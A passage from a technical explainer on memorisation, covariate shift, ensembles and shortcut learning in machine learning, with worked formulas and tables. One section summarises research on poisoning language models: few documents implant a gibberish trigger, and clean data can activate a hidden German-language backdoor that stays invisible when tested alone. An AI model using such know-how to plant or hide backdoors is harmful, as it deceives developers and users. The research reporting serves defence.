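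Part of the benefit of memorisation comes from how people collected the data. In the pairs with the strongest influence, the training and test images were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same set, and CIFAR-100 has many of these. More than 80% of the pairs had weaker influence, and their images looked alike but mostly came from different sets. Deployment data will contain fewer near-copies of the training images, so memorisation probably helps less there.

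### Telling a rare case from an error

Robust statistics and Feldman's theory imply opposite treatments of the same example. Suppose one record at the blood pressure clinic shows a difference of 40 between a patient's arms. The patient may have a narrowed artery, or someone may have mistyped a digit. Trimming discards the record, which is right if the digit was mistyped, and memorisation keeps it, which is right if the artery is narrowed.

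Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, put this conflict into a formula. Suppose the training procedure cuts off extreme values at a level τ. Cutting off genuine rare values shifts the estimate by about τ^(−β), where a smaller β means a heavier tail. Bad examples, a share ε of the data, shift it by about ετ^γ, since a higher cut-off gives them more influence. The best cut-off balances the two, and the resulting error is proportional to

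$$\varepsilon^{2\beta/(\beta+\gamma)}$$

With β = γ = 1, the error grows in proportion to ε, the share of bad data. With a heavier tail, β = 0.5, it grows as ε^(2/3). Without rare values to protect, the error would typically grow as ε², so a small share of bad data would do very little harm. A little contamination therefore increases the error more when a dataset depends more on its rare examples.

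Resolving the conflict requires more information about the example than its memorisation score. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation research, notes that useful rare examples and mislabelled ones both score highly. Only the useful ones improve predictions on other examples, and checking this requires other examples from the same rare group. If there are none, someone has to repeat the measurement or ask an expert.

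Methods that limit memorisation for other reasons also affect rare groups most. One is differential privacy, which limits how much any single training example can change the model. Feldman cites results in which it reduced accuracy on photographs of house numbers from 92.8% to 82.7%. *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (2026) attributes its effect on atypical examples to their dependence on memorisation.

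### Malicious documents in language models

Adding clean training data does not always weaken the effect of bad examples. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and added a fixed number of documents designed to make the model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. One hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked about equally well at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest and the documents made up only 0.00016% of their training text.

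Feldman's theory suggests why the share of malicious documents mattered so little. The phrase appeared only in those documents, so they formed a small group of their own that no clean example contradicted. The experiments covered only simple behaviours, however, and did not test whether the effect survives later safety training. Further training on clean text gradually weakened a similar attack.

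The share of corrupted text in the training data affects a model's overall quality. Halder and colleagues corrupted a larger fraction of the training text and measured how much worse the models predicted clean text. The decline in quality grew roughly as a power of the corrupted share, with an exponent that varied with model size and training time. In this setting, the corrupted text competes with plentiful clean text of the same kind.

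Adding clean data can strengthen an attack. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model on 5,000 examples meant to teach it to answer in German, a harmless trait, whenever a trigger appeared. These examples had no effect on their own. After the researchers added 100,000 clean examples of the same task without the trigger, the model answered in German 72% of the time when the trigger appeared and never otherwise.

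Clarke and colleagues explain this with a regression model, which a small example can illustrate. Let the task be a feature with value 3 and the trigger a feature with value 1, and let the label be 1 when the trait is present. If every example contains both features and has the label 1, the minimum-norm weights are 0.3 for the task and 0.1 for the trigger, so the trigger alone predicts only 0.1. Adding clean examples, which contain only the task and have the label 0, forces the task's weight to 0 and the trigger's to 1.

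The attack still needed a minimum number of bad examples, no matter how many clean ones the researchers added. But a suspicious batch could show no effect when tested alone, even if it would change the model once mixed with ordinary data.

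## Covariate shift: how thinly covered inputs come to dominate the error

A model can also fail in deployment even when every training example is correct. Under covariate shift, in which only the mix of inputs changes, errors grow mainly along directions in which the training inputs varied little. For ordinary least squares, an exact formula gives the size of this effect.

### The exact error of least squares

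Suppose a model is trained on n examples with p features, where n > p. The label is a weighted sum of the features plus independent noise of variance σ², and the weights are the same in deployment. The training inputs follow a normal distribution. Both training and deployment inputs centre on zero, with variances λ_i and r_i respectively along direction i. Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021), in *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, derived the expected error on the deployment inputs.

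Let X be the table of training inputs, with one row per example, and Xᵀ the same table with rows and columns swapped. Write the n labels as Xw + ε, where w holds the true weights and ε the label noise. The weights ŵ that least squares learns are

$$\hat w = (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top (Xw + \varepsilon) = w + (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top\varepsilon$$

The noise averages to zero, so the learned weights are correct on average. The model therefore has no bias at any input, however unusual, and all of its error is variance.

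For given training inputs, the errors in the weights have covariance matrix σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹. The expected squared error in deployment is then σ² times the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of Σ\*(XᵀX)⁻¹, where Σ\* is the covariance matrix of the deployment inputs. For normally distributed inputs, (XᵀX)⁻¹ averages Σ⁻¹/(n − p − 1) over all training sets, which gives

$$\text{error} = \sigma^2 \cdot \frac{p}{n-p-1}\cdot\frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\frac{r_i}{\lambda_i}$$

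The formula leaves out the noise in the new label and holds only when n is larger than p + 1. Without a shift, every ratio is 1, and the formula matches Belkin, Hsu and Xu's for models below the interpolation threshold. The number of examples affects only the middle factor, and the structure of the data affects only the average ratio.

### An example with two directions

With two features, 103 training examples and σ² = 1, each direction adds a hundredth of its ratio of deployment variance to training variance to the error. In this example, the training variance is 1.9 along a strong direction and 0.1 along a weak one. The table shows four possible deployment distributions, each with a total variance of 2.

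| Deployment variance (strong, weak) | r/λ, strong | r/λ, weak | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.99, 0.01 | 1.05 | 0.1 | 0.011 |
| 1.9, 0.1 (no shift) | 1 | 1 | 0.020 |
| 1, 1 | 0.53 | 10 | 0.105 |
| 0.1, 1.9 | 0.05 | 19 | 0.191 |

Swapping the two variances makes the average ratio about 9.5, so the error rises from 0.02 to 0.19. The weak direction accounts for more than 99% of that error. The vascular clinic is a milder case. The difference between arms has a variance of 100 there, compared with 10 in the training data. If the variance along the long axis stays the same, the ratios are 1 and 10, and the error is 5.5 times as large as it would be without the shift.

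More data of the same kind can bring the error back to 0.02 after the swap, but it takes 956 examples, more than nine times the original number. A balanced training set, with variance 1 along each direction, reaches 0.02 with only 103 examples, and that error stays the same for any deployment distribution with a total variance of 2.

A training set that copies the deployment distribution also gives 0.02, but a lower error is possible. If the total training variance has to stay at 2, the sum of r_i/λ_i is smallest when each λ_i is proportional to the square root of r_i. For the swapped deployment, this gives training variances of 0.37 and 1.63 and an error of 0.014. The first bit of variation along a direction reduces the error much more than later additions, so directions that vary little in deployment should get more than their proportional share of the training variance.

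If the weak direction is missing from the training data, no number of examples will help. Infinitely many weights then fit the data equally well, and the minimum-norm solution sets the weight along the missing direction to zero. If the true weight is 1 and the deployment variance there is 1.9, the error from that direction is 1.9 for any n. This error is bias, whereas the errors in the table come from variance. A direction that is almost missing has a similar effect in practice, since with a training variance of 0.0001 it would take about 950,000 examples to bring the error down to 0.02.

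The exact factor n − p − 1 requires normally distributed inputs, but for large n the error is close to the same formula under many other distributions. The linear relation between inputs and label is essential. Suppose the label equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 beyond it, while all training inputs lie between 0 and 1. A straight line fits these data perfectly but predicts 2 at x = 2, where the right answer is 1, and more examples between 0 and 1 will not correct it. When the relation is linear and the noise has constant variance, reweighting the training examples to resemble deployment only adds variance, because the unweighted fit is already unbiased.

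### One model or one per source

When training data come from several sources with different inputs, a common approach is to train a separate model on each source and average their predictions. Suppose one clinic supplies 103 patients whose data have variances of 1.9 and 0.1 along two input directions, another supplies 103 with the variances reversed, and the deployment variance is 1 along both. Each clinic's own model has an error of 0.105. Averaging the two models' predictions reduces the error to about 0.05, because their errors are independent. One model trained on all 206 patients has an error of about 0.01, because the combined data cover both directions well.

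Ramchandran and Mukherjee (2026), in *Pooling Versus Ensembling for Ridge Regression Under Covariate Shift*, study data sources that have different average inputs but share the same randomly drawn true weights. They prove that for large n and p, a single ridge model trained on the combined data with a well-chosen penalty always beats an average of separately tuned models. Without a penalty, the average can do better when the combined data are at the interpolation threshold, because each separate model then has more features than examples and avoids the error peak. The result does not apply when the sources also differ in how inputs relate to labels, the setting that motivated much of the earlier work on such averages.

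### Easy and hard shifts

Tripuraneni and colleagues rank shifts by how the ratio r_i/λ_i varies across directions. A shift is hard if the ratio is larger in directions where λ_i is smaller and the total deployment variance is at least as large as in training. It is easy if the ratio is smaller in those directions and the total is no larger than in training. Two shifts can be compared in the same way by dividing the deployment variances of one by those of the other. The rows of the table above run from easiest to hardest, and least squares always has a higher error under a harder shift.

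Image corruptions illustrate both kinds. Adding independent noise of variance s to every pixel raises every r_i by s, so the ratio becomes 1 + s/λ_i, which is largest where λ_i is smallest. Blurring mostly removes fine detail, which varies little in natural photographs, so it shrinks the ratios in those same directions. *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift* (2024) tested minimum-norm regression on real images and found that its error was lower on blurred images than on unshifted ones, and higher on noisy ones.

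Many pairs of shifts cannot be ranked by severity. Tripuraneni and colleagues give an example with training variances of 0.6, 0.24, 0.12 and 0.04 in four directions. One shift changes them to 0.04, 0.12, 0.6 and 0.24, and another to 0.24, 0.04, 0.12 and 0.6. The first shift puts most of the variance in the third direction, while the second puts most of it in the fourth, which has the least training variance. By the least-squares formula, the second shift gives an error about 1.4 times as large as the first. In the more complex models described next, however, which shift was worse depended on the model's size and nonlinear function.

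### Models with more parameters than examples

Tripuraneni and colleagues then analysed random-feature regression, a simplified neural network with one hidden layer. The weights into the hidden units are random, and training adjusts only the weights out of them. They derived the exact bias and variance in the limit where the numbers of examples, input features and hidden units grow in proportion. Both terms average over all sources of randomness, including the first-layer weights.

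In a very wide network of this kind, when the deployment inputs have the same total variance as the training inputs, the contributions of direction i are proportional to

$$\text{squared bias: } r_i\left(\frac{\kappa}{\lambda_i+\kappa}\right)^2 \qquad\qquad \text{variance: } \frac{r_i\lambda_i}{(\lambda_i+\kappa)^2}$$

Here κ is a threshold like the one in the benign overfitting calculation, and it falls as the dataset grows. For directions with λ_i far above κ, the variance term is proportional to r_i/λ_i, as in least squares. Directions with λ_i far below κ add little variance, but almost all of their signal becomes bias. A shift towards thinly covered directions therefore still raises the error, but mostly through bias.

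This is why harder shifts always raise the bias when the inputs' total variance stays the same. They also raise the total error if label noise is below a limit set by the hidden units' nonlinear function. For ReLU, a common choice that replaces negative values with zero, the limit is about 0.36 when the inputs have an average variance of 1. Above the limit, an easy shift can have a higher error than a hard one, because the noise that the model fitted lies mainly in the stronger directions. In one case with four times as many input features as training examples, a well-chosen ridge penalty made the error higher for harder shifts again.

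Adding hidden units helps under shift as well. For an unregularised network with N hidden units and more hidden units than examples, the error has the form

$$\text{error} = A + C\,\frac{n}{N-n}$$

where A and C depend on the shift but not on N. As N grows, the second term shrinks for shifted and unshifted inputs alike. It shrinks by more under a hard shift, because C is larger there, so the gap between the two errors narrows. However, the gap does not close, because A is also larger under a hard shift and no amount of width reduces it. Only different data, or much more of the same data, can do that.

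The formula also explains why the errors on shifted and unshifted inputs lie on a straight line as the width changes. Both are linear in n/(N − n), so each is linear in the other. The slope is the ratio of the two values of C, which is at least 1 for a hard shift and at most 1 for an easy one. The line is exact only without regularisation, though a small ridge penalty bends it only slightly. Below the interpolation threshold the linear relationship fails badly, because A and C then change with width. Measured accuracies of image classifiers often follow similar lines, but those classifiers differ in much more than width, so the formula explains only part of that pattern.

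The best ridge penalty also depends on the shift. In one calculation with twice as many examples as input features, Tripuraneni and colleagues tuned the penalty on either unshifted data, which follow the training distribution, or shifted data. Tuning on shifted data removed the double-descent peak, while tuning on unshifted data left a bump in the error under hard shifts, though no longer at the interpolation threshold. For small networks under hard shifts, the penalty tuned on shifted data was much stronger than the one tuned on unshifted data. The two penalties became equal in the limit of infinite width.

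These results require stronger assumptions than the least-squares formula does. The inputs are Gaussian, the true relation is linear, and the true weights are about equally large in every direction, so the same change in input matters as much in a thin direction as in a strong one. The network cannot learn its own features. If the deployment inputs also differ in overall scale, some nonlinear functions make the bias rise with width.

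### Benign overfitting after a shift

Benign overfitting can survive a shift if the deployment inputs vary little in the weak directions that absorbed the noise. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models*, proved a bound for any deployment covariance matrix. For the minimum-norm solution with k strong directions, label noise adds at most, up to constant factors,

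$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\le k}\frac{r_i}{\lambda_i} + \frac{n}{S^2}\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i r_i\right)$$

where S is again the sum of the weak training variances. The first term is the least-squares formula applied to the strong directions. In the second, r_i is multiplied by λ_i instead of divided by it. The model spreads the noise over all the weak directions, so the weight along any one of them is tiny.

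The earlier dataset has 100 examples, ten strong directions of variance 1 and 10,000 weak ones of variance 0.001. Without a shift, the noise fitted in the weak directions adds about 0.01 to the error. If deployment inputs have a variance of 1 in ten of the weak directions and none in the other weak ones, the ratio r_i/λ_i is 1,000 in those ten, but the total weak variance is still 10, so the noise still adds only about 0.01. If all 10,000 weak directions have a variance of 1, the noise adds about 9.

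Tang and colleagues conclude that the training data must have many weak directions, while the deployment data need only have a small total variance in those directions, however it is spread. The signal must also lie almost entirely in the strong directions, because almost all of any true effect along the ten shifted directions would become error. In simulations that met their conditions, the error fell roughly as 1/n for every size of shift they tried, although larger shifts always gave higher errors.

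They also study a case where the weak variance in deployment is too large. There are k strong directions with training variance 1 and about √n weak ones with training variance 1/√n, while every direction has variance 1 in deployment. The true weights along the weak directions are zero. A ridge penalty of a on the squared weights leaves an error of roughly

$$\underbrace{\frac{a^2}{n^2}}_{\text{bias, strong directions}} + \underbrace{\frac{n}{a^2}}_{\text{variance, weak directions}}$$

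for penalties well above √n, if the signal and the noise are of size 1. A larger penalty suppresses the noise in the weak directions but also shrinks the useful weights. The best compromise is a = n^(3/4), and the error then falls only as 1/√n. Tang and colleagues prove that no other ridge penalty gives a faster rate.

Principal component regression avoids the compromise. It finds the k directions in which the training inputs vary most and fits ordinary least squares to those alone. In this example its error falls as 1/n, because it gives almost no weight to the weak directions. In simulations, the fitted exponents were −0.99 for this method and −0.48 for the best ridge penalty. But the method works here only because the weak directions have no effect on the label. A model for the vascular clinic that kept only the strongest direction would leave out the difference between a patient's arms,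 which may be the most important information in that setting.

### Shift as a random reweighting of the population

In all these examples, the shift moves variance towards or away from particular directions. Populations can also differ through many small, unplanned changes, as when several laboratories repeat the same experiment. *Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts* (Jeong and Rothenhäusler, 2024) models these changes as a random reweighting. It divides the possible input-label pairs into m regions that are equally likely in the target population. Each region gets a random positive weight, and applying these weights to the target population gives the training population.

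The regions cover inputs and labels together, so this is not pure covariate shift. Both P(x) and P(y | x) change a little. Zhang and Rothenhäusler (2026), in *Summary-powered prediction under distribution shift*, give a simple consequence. Suppose some quantity has variance v in the target population. Its average over n training examples then varies around the target average with variance of about

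$$v\left(\frac{1}{n} + \delta^2\right)$$

where δ² is the variance of the random weights divided by m. The term 1/n comes from sampling, and δ² comes from the reweighting of the population itself.

More examples from the same source reduce only the first term. If δ² is 0.001, then 1,000 examples are worth as much as 500 from the target population, 100,000 are worth about 990, and no number of them is worth more than 1,000. For a linear model with many more examples than features, the expected error is about σ²p(1/n + δ²). The ratio r_i/λ_i does not appear because a random reweighting does not favour any direction.

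The extra error counts as variance if we average over all the source populations that could have arisen. If the source is fixed, the same amount counts as bias instead, by the law of total variance. Either way, it behaves like variance in that averaging over sources reduces it. With δ² = 0.001 and independent reweightings, 10,000 examples from each of ten clinics give a variance of 0.00011v, compared with 0.00101v for 100,000 examples from one clinic.

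Some sources are closer to the target than others, so equal weights are not always best. Jeong and Rothenhäusler trained a model on Californian data to predict incomes in another American state, and then added data from Puerto Rico. The error for Washington rose as soon as they added the Puerto Rican data, while the error for Texas fell at first and then rose. They gave each source a single weight, chosen so that the weighted mix of about 500 occupations resembled the target state's. This kept the error low for both states, but weighting individual examples by their inputs did not.

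There is evidence that real shifts can look like this. Zhang and Rothenhäusler compared five years of daily sales from ten shops. The standardised differences between shops in the sales and calendar data were roughly normally distributed, but with a larger variance than sampling alone would produce. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, analysed 680 studies in which 65 sites tested 25 social science hypotheses. They used data from one site to predict the result at another. Even after adjusting for differences in age, education and other recorded traits, the predicted ranges missed the actual result too often, so covariate shift alone did not explain the differences between sites.

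The covariate shift was still informative. When Jin and colleagues measured both shifts on a standardised scale, the change in P(y | x) was often no larger than the change in P(x). Ranges based on this pattern reliably contained the actual results and were much narrower than ranges that allowed for the worst possible shift. This is useful because a new population's inputs are usually available before its labels.

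Random reweighting poorly models a deliberate change in who is in the data. Jin and colleagues give the example of one study recruiting students and another recruiting only middle-aged people, and the move to a vascular clinic is similar. Such shifts are large in a few directions, so the r/λ ratios describe them better. Real shifts may combine both kinds. *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting* (2026) multiplies a fixed covariate-shift factor by a random one, and *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2025) extends the random model to populations that change over time.

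## Bias and variance measured in neural networks on shifted data

In linear models, distribution shift can increase bias or variance. The added error is all variance in ordinary least squares and mostly bias in very wide networks with random features. For trained image classifiers, the best direct measurement points to bias.

### Corrupted photographs

After testing their CIFAR-10 networks on ordinary photographs, Yang and colleagues measured the networks' bias and variance again on CIFAR-10-C. This benchmark applies 15 kinds of corruption, including random noise, blur and weather effects, to the CIFAR-10 test images. The networks had trained only on clean images.

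Both terms rose. Their plots show approximately these ranges across networks of different widths and depths:

| | Clean images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Squared bias | 0.10 to 0.35 | 0.35 to 0.55 |
| Variance | 0.03 to 0.09 | 0.08 to 0.18 |

The errors are sums over the ten class probabilities, so a model that gives every class a probability of 0.1 has an error of 0.9. Comparing the ends of the ranges suggests that squared bias rose by 0.2 to 0.25 and variance by 0.05 to 0.1. Variance roughly doubled, but bias accounted for about 70% to 80% of the added error.

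High bias means that networks trained on different samples make the same mistakes. If they all classify a blurred dog as a cat, another network trained on a new sample of clean photographs will probably do the same.

Some of this bias may be noise, because Yang and colleagues' bias estimate includes noise. A heavily corrupted image keeps its original label even if nobody could still recognise the object, so the noise probably rises along with the true bias.

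Yang and colleagues compared networks with 18, 34 and 50 layers on the corrupted images. As on clean images, bias fell with depth while variance rose slightly. The fall in bias was larger, so deeper networks had lower total error.

### What averaging can repair

A common way to make a model more reliable is to train several copies and average their predictions. For squared error, Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, use a long-established formula for the expected error of such an ensemble. With K models from the same training procedure, and leaving out noise, it is

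$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \frac{1}{K}\,\text{var} + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\text{cov}$$

Here cov is the covariance between two members' predictions, which measures how far they deviate from the average prediction in the same direction. The bias stays the same because the average of K predictions has the same expected value as one prediction. The other two terms come from expanding the variance of the average, which contains K variances and K(K − 1) covariances, all divided by K².

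As an illustration, suppose that the squared bias is 0.30 and the variance is 0.05. These are invented values, not measurements.

| Models K | Error, independent models | Error, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.350 | 0.350 |
| 2 | 0.325 | 0.338 |
| 5 | 0.310 | 0.330 |
| 10 | 0.305 | 0.328 |
| Unlimited | 0.300 | 0.325 |

Averaging ten independent models removes 90% of the variance but only 13% of the error. Lowering a single model's squared bias by a sixth, from 0.30 to 0.25, would reduce the error as much as averaging an unlimited number of independent models.

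The members of an ensemble are rarely independent. A deep ensemble, the usual kind for neural networks, trains every member on the same data and varies only the initial weights and the order of the examples, so all members share the errors caused by the training sample. By the law of total variance, the covariance between two members equals the variance that remains after averaging over all initial weights and example orders. A deep ensemble therefore cannot remove it.

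Neal and colleagues measured two parts of the variance separately on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers. As overparameterised networks grew wider, the variance due to initial weights and training order shrank, while the variance due to the training sample levelled off. Deep ensembles should therefore remove less variance in very wide networks.

Averaging an ensemble can lower its bias if the members differ by design. Suppose one kind of network predicts 0.2 too high on average and another 0.1 too low. Averaging one of each gives a prediction only 0.05 too high. Gupta and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100 with networks of 28, 40 and 52 layers. Ensembles that mixed depths had much lower bias and somewhat higher variance than ensembles of a single depth, and they beat 40-layer ensembles with about the same number of parameters. Mixing widths gave no such advantage. The result suggests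 a remedy for bias under shift, but they did not test it, because they used cross-entropy and unshifted images.

### Deep ensembles under shift

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, a benchmark by Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), helped make deep ensembles a standard remedy for shift. The researchers tested image classifiers for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet on 16 kinds of corruption at five intensities. Ensembles of ten networks had the highest accuracy of the methods compared, and at high intensities their confidence matched their accuracy best. Five networks gave most of the gain, although adding more, up to 50, still helped slightly. Ensembles also did best at most levels of shift in a test on 37 million online advertisements, where the researchers randomly replaced some input categories.

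More recent ImageNet results show how much of the damage remains. *ImageNet-C* applies similar corruptions to ImageNet at five levels of severity. *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers* (2025) reports these scores:

| | Single model | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, mildest corruption | 70.4% | 73.1% |
| Accuracy, worst corruption | 32.0% | 36.0% |
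| Squared error, mildest corruption | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Squared error, worst corruption | 0.80 | 0.76 |

The ensemble's advantage over the single model was larger under heavy corruption, as expected if variance grows with shift. But the ensemble still lost 37.1 percentage points between the mildest and worst levels, compared with 38.5 for the single model. Averaging reduced the squared error from 0.80 to 0.76, and the remaining error consists of bias, noise and the variance that the members share.

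The size of the gain depends on the kind of data:

- On CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity, *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) reports an accuracy of 55.8% for a single network and higher accuracy for deep ensembles. BatchEnsemble, a cheaper method whose members share most of their weights, behaved almost like a single network.
- On three small tabular datasets, *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) found that all methods had the same accuracy under shift on two of them, and that BatchEnsemble was the most accurate on the third.
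- On graph data, such as networks of linked documents or molecules, *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that ensembles raised the probability given to the correct label by less than 1%, compared with about 20% in classic image benchmarks. Under covariate shift the gain was just as small or smaller.

*Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift* (2026) trained 20 networks to identify sleep stages and found diminishing gains on validation data when the ensemble grew beyond ten members, as the formula predicts.

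Bayesian model averaging, which combines networks in proportion to how plausible their weights are given the training data and a prior belief about the weights, can make predictions worse under shift. If the training inputs never vary along some direction, the data do not constrain the weights along it, so the networks keep whatever weights the prior allows. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021) shows that random pixel noise adds variation along all such directions and badly hurts these models. Convolutional networks, which process images patch by patch, coped well with sideways shifts of the image, which leave the variation within small patches unchanged. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights avoids the problem because it pushes the unused weights towards zero.

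### Whether one larger network does as well

An ensemble of four networks takes four times as much computation to run as one of them, so a fair comparison is with a single larger network. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, compared ensembles with 137 single CIFAR-10 models and 78 single ImageNet models. A single model's error on shifted data has a nearly linear relationship with its error on ordinary test data, and the ensembles fell on the same line. They were more accurate than their members on shifted data only by as much as their higher accuracy on ordinary data predicted.

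In one comparison, an ensemble of four ResNet18 networks and one wider network both had a squared error of 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, a new test set that other researchers collected by the original procedure. The ensemble and the wider network also tended to improve over a single ResNet18 on the same images, with a correlation between their gains of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1.

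Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in their networks and found no improvement under medium or strong corruption. This may not contradict Abe and colleagues, who claim only that a single network does as well as an ensemble under shift if it matches the ensemble on ordinary data. Doubling the filters may not have achieved that match. The question is less settled for the strongest corruptions, because the matched pairs that Abe and colleagues tested faced milder shifts.

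*Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) argues that single networks cannot match an ensemble of 100 when forecasting El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific. But it compares the ensemble with single networks of the same architecture, so it does not contradict Abe and colleagues either.

Abe and colleagues still recommend ensembles as a simple way to improve a model, because training one network to match an ensemble can be difficult. But their results suggest that ensembles offer no special protection against shift.

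### Averaging weights instead of predictions

Weight averaging combines the parameters of several networks into one network, which takes no more compute to run than a single member. It approximates an ensemble when the networks' weights are close together. Each network's prediction then differs from the averaged network's by an amount roughly proportional to the difference in weights. The weight differences sum to zero, so the prediction differences largely cancel when the predictions are averaged, and the remaining gap between the ensemble and the averaged network is on the order of the squared distance between the weights.

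Ramé and colleagues therefore add a fourth term to the ensemble formula:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \frac{1}{K}\,\text{var} + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\text{cov} + O(\Delta^2)$$

The locality term, O(Δ²), grows with Δ, the largest distance between any member's weights and the average. More varied networks have a lower covariance term, but their weights are usually further apart, which raises the locality term. The DiWA method starts every run from the same pretrained network and varies settings such as the learning rate within a narrow range. With extreme settings, the averaged network could do worse than its members.

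They tested DiWA on DomainBed, a collection of five image datasets that each contain several styles or locations, with one always held out for testing. The average accuracies were:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single network | 65.6% |
| Ensemble of 20 networks | 67.2% |
| Average weights of 20 networks | 67.6% |
| Average weights of 60 networks | 68.0% |

Weight averaging did as well as the ensemble and took a twentieth of the compute to run. The version with 60 networks also combined runs on three different splits of the training data, which should reduce the variance due to the training sample, but the total gain was still only 2.4 percentage points.

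Ramé and colleagues explain when weight averaging works by linking variance to covariate shift, a change in the inputs, and bias to concept shift, a change in the labelling rule. They prove that variance grows as deployment inputs move away from the training inputs, assuming a very wide network whose internal features barely change during training. When the labelling rule changes, all the averaged models have learned the old rule, so averaging cannot help. As expected, weight averaging failed on a dataset of coloured digits in which the relation between colour and label reversed at test time.

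Variance is not the main problem under every covariate shift, as Yang and colleagues' measurements on CIFAR-10-C show. Ramé and colleagues' bias formula has a second part for inputs that the training distribution could never produce, which include many corrupted photographs. The theorem describes how variance changes with distance, not whether it exceeds bias. Ramé and colleagues nevertheless write that variance dominates when the inputs change, and *The Mean is the Mirage* (2026) repeats their claim to support merging medical imaging models from different hospitals.

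Later work has refined the method without settling why it works so well. *On Defining Neural Averaging* (2025) notes that averaging fine-tuned models substantially improves performance on shifted data but describes the reason as unclear. *Trajectory Soup* (2026) averages checkpoints from several training runs of a language model. It proves that equal weights minimise the variance if every checkpoint has the same sum of covariances with all the averaged checkpoints, including itself. Equal weights minimise the total error only if the choice of weights does not affect the bias.

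### Why there are few measurements for large models

Yang and colleagues trained six networks for each size they measured, and Neal and colleagues trained 50. Gupta and colleagues describe a more accurate bootstrap that also resamples each resampled dataset. With ten samples at each level, it takes 110 training runs. Splitting the data takes less computation, but it is unclear whether the model should be made smaller to match the smaller training sets. Few organisations could afford to repeat the training of a large language model even a few times to estimate its bias and variance.

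Fine-tuning one pretrained model several times is practical, but it measures only part of the variance. The pretrained weights stay fixed, so any error that came from the pretraining sample counts as bias. *Asymmetric Duos* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned from the same starting point tend to end up close together and make similar predictions, which limits the gain from ensembling them.

For squared error, two training runs are enough to estimate how much an infinitely large deep ensemble would lower the error. The estimate is half the average squared difference between the two networks' predictions. It needs no labels, so a developer can compute it on deployment inputs. If it is small compared with the error on a few labelled deployment examples, training more copies will not help much.

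## Features that predict well in training and fail in deployment

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably in deployment. A test set from the same source usually contains the same shortcut, so the test error does not reveal the problem.

### How a shortcut forms

Suppose a model must tell waterbirds from land birds in photographs. In 95% of the training images the background matches the bird, with water behind waterbirds and land behind land birds. The model can also read the bird's shape, but blur and odd poses make that reading correct only 90% of the time, independently of the background. Code each feature, and the label, as +1 for waterbird and −1 for land bird. Least squares on a very large training set then gives

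$$\text{prediction} = 0.67 \times \text{background} + 0.32 \times \text{shape}$$

When the background and the bird's shape disagree, the model follows the background, so it correctly classifies 95% of images like those in training. If the backgrounds in deployment are unrelated to the bird, its accuracy falls to 50%, although shape alone would still give 90%.

A model that relies on the background has learned correctly from its training images, because the background is the better evidence in them. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off between a model's reliance on such a feature and the model's test loss, so using the feature can improve predictions on data like the training data.

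Training on more images from the same source makes the model more likely to learn the shortcut. Whether it follows background or shape depends only on the 14% of images in which the two disagree, and the background is right in about 68% of those. In about 7% of training sets of 100 images, shape is right more often than background, and a model trained on one of those sets would follow shape. With 1,000 images, this happens in fewer than one set in 10,000. When deployment backgrounds are random, the variance falls from about 0.03 with 100 training images to 0.0003 with 10,000, but the squared bias stays at 0.69. Averaging several retrained models would not help, since nearly all of them make the same mistake.

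When a shortcut fails, the change can count as either kind of shift, depending on what we treat as the input. A birdwatcher could name the bird from the full photograph whatever the background, so for whole images only the mix of inputs has changed. If the input is just the background and an imperfect reading of the bird's shape, the relation between input and label has changed too.

### Adding a second scanner

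Data from a new source can create a shortcut that the old data did not contain. In *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models*, Sourget, Claßen and colleagues (2026) trained networks to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in chest X-rays from a hospital that used two scanners. The disease appeared in 270 of the 43,047 training images from the Philips scanner but only 36 of the 43,413 from the Imaging Dynamics scanner. The scanners' images differ in texture, so texture was correlated with the label.

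The table gives the AUC, the chance that a network scores a random diseased image above a random healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Training images | All test images | Philips test images | Imaging Dynamics test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philips only | 0.652 | 0.607 | 0.666 |
| Both scanners | 0.796 | 0.636 | 0.525 |

Adding the second scanner greatly improved the overall score, but the networks did little better than guessing on that scanner's images. The overall score is higher than the score on either scanner's images, which suggests that much of it comes from telling the scanners apart. Given the counts in the test set, a classifier that knew only which scanner took each image would have an AUC of about 0.73.

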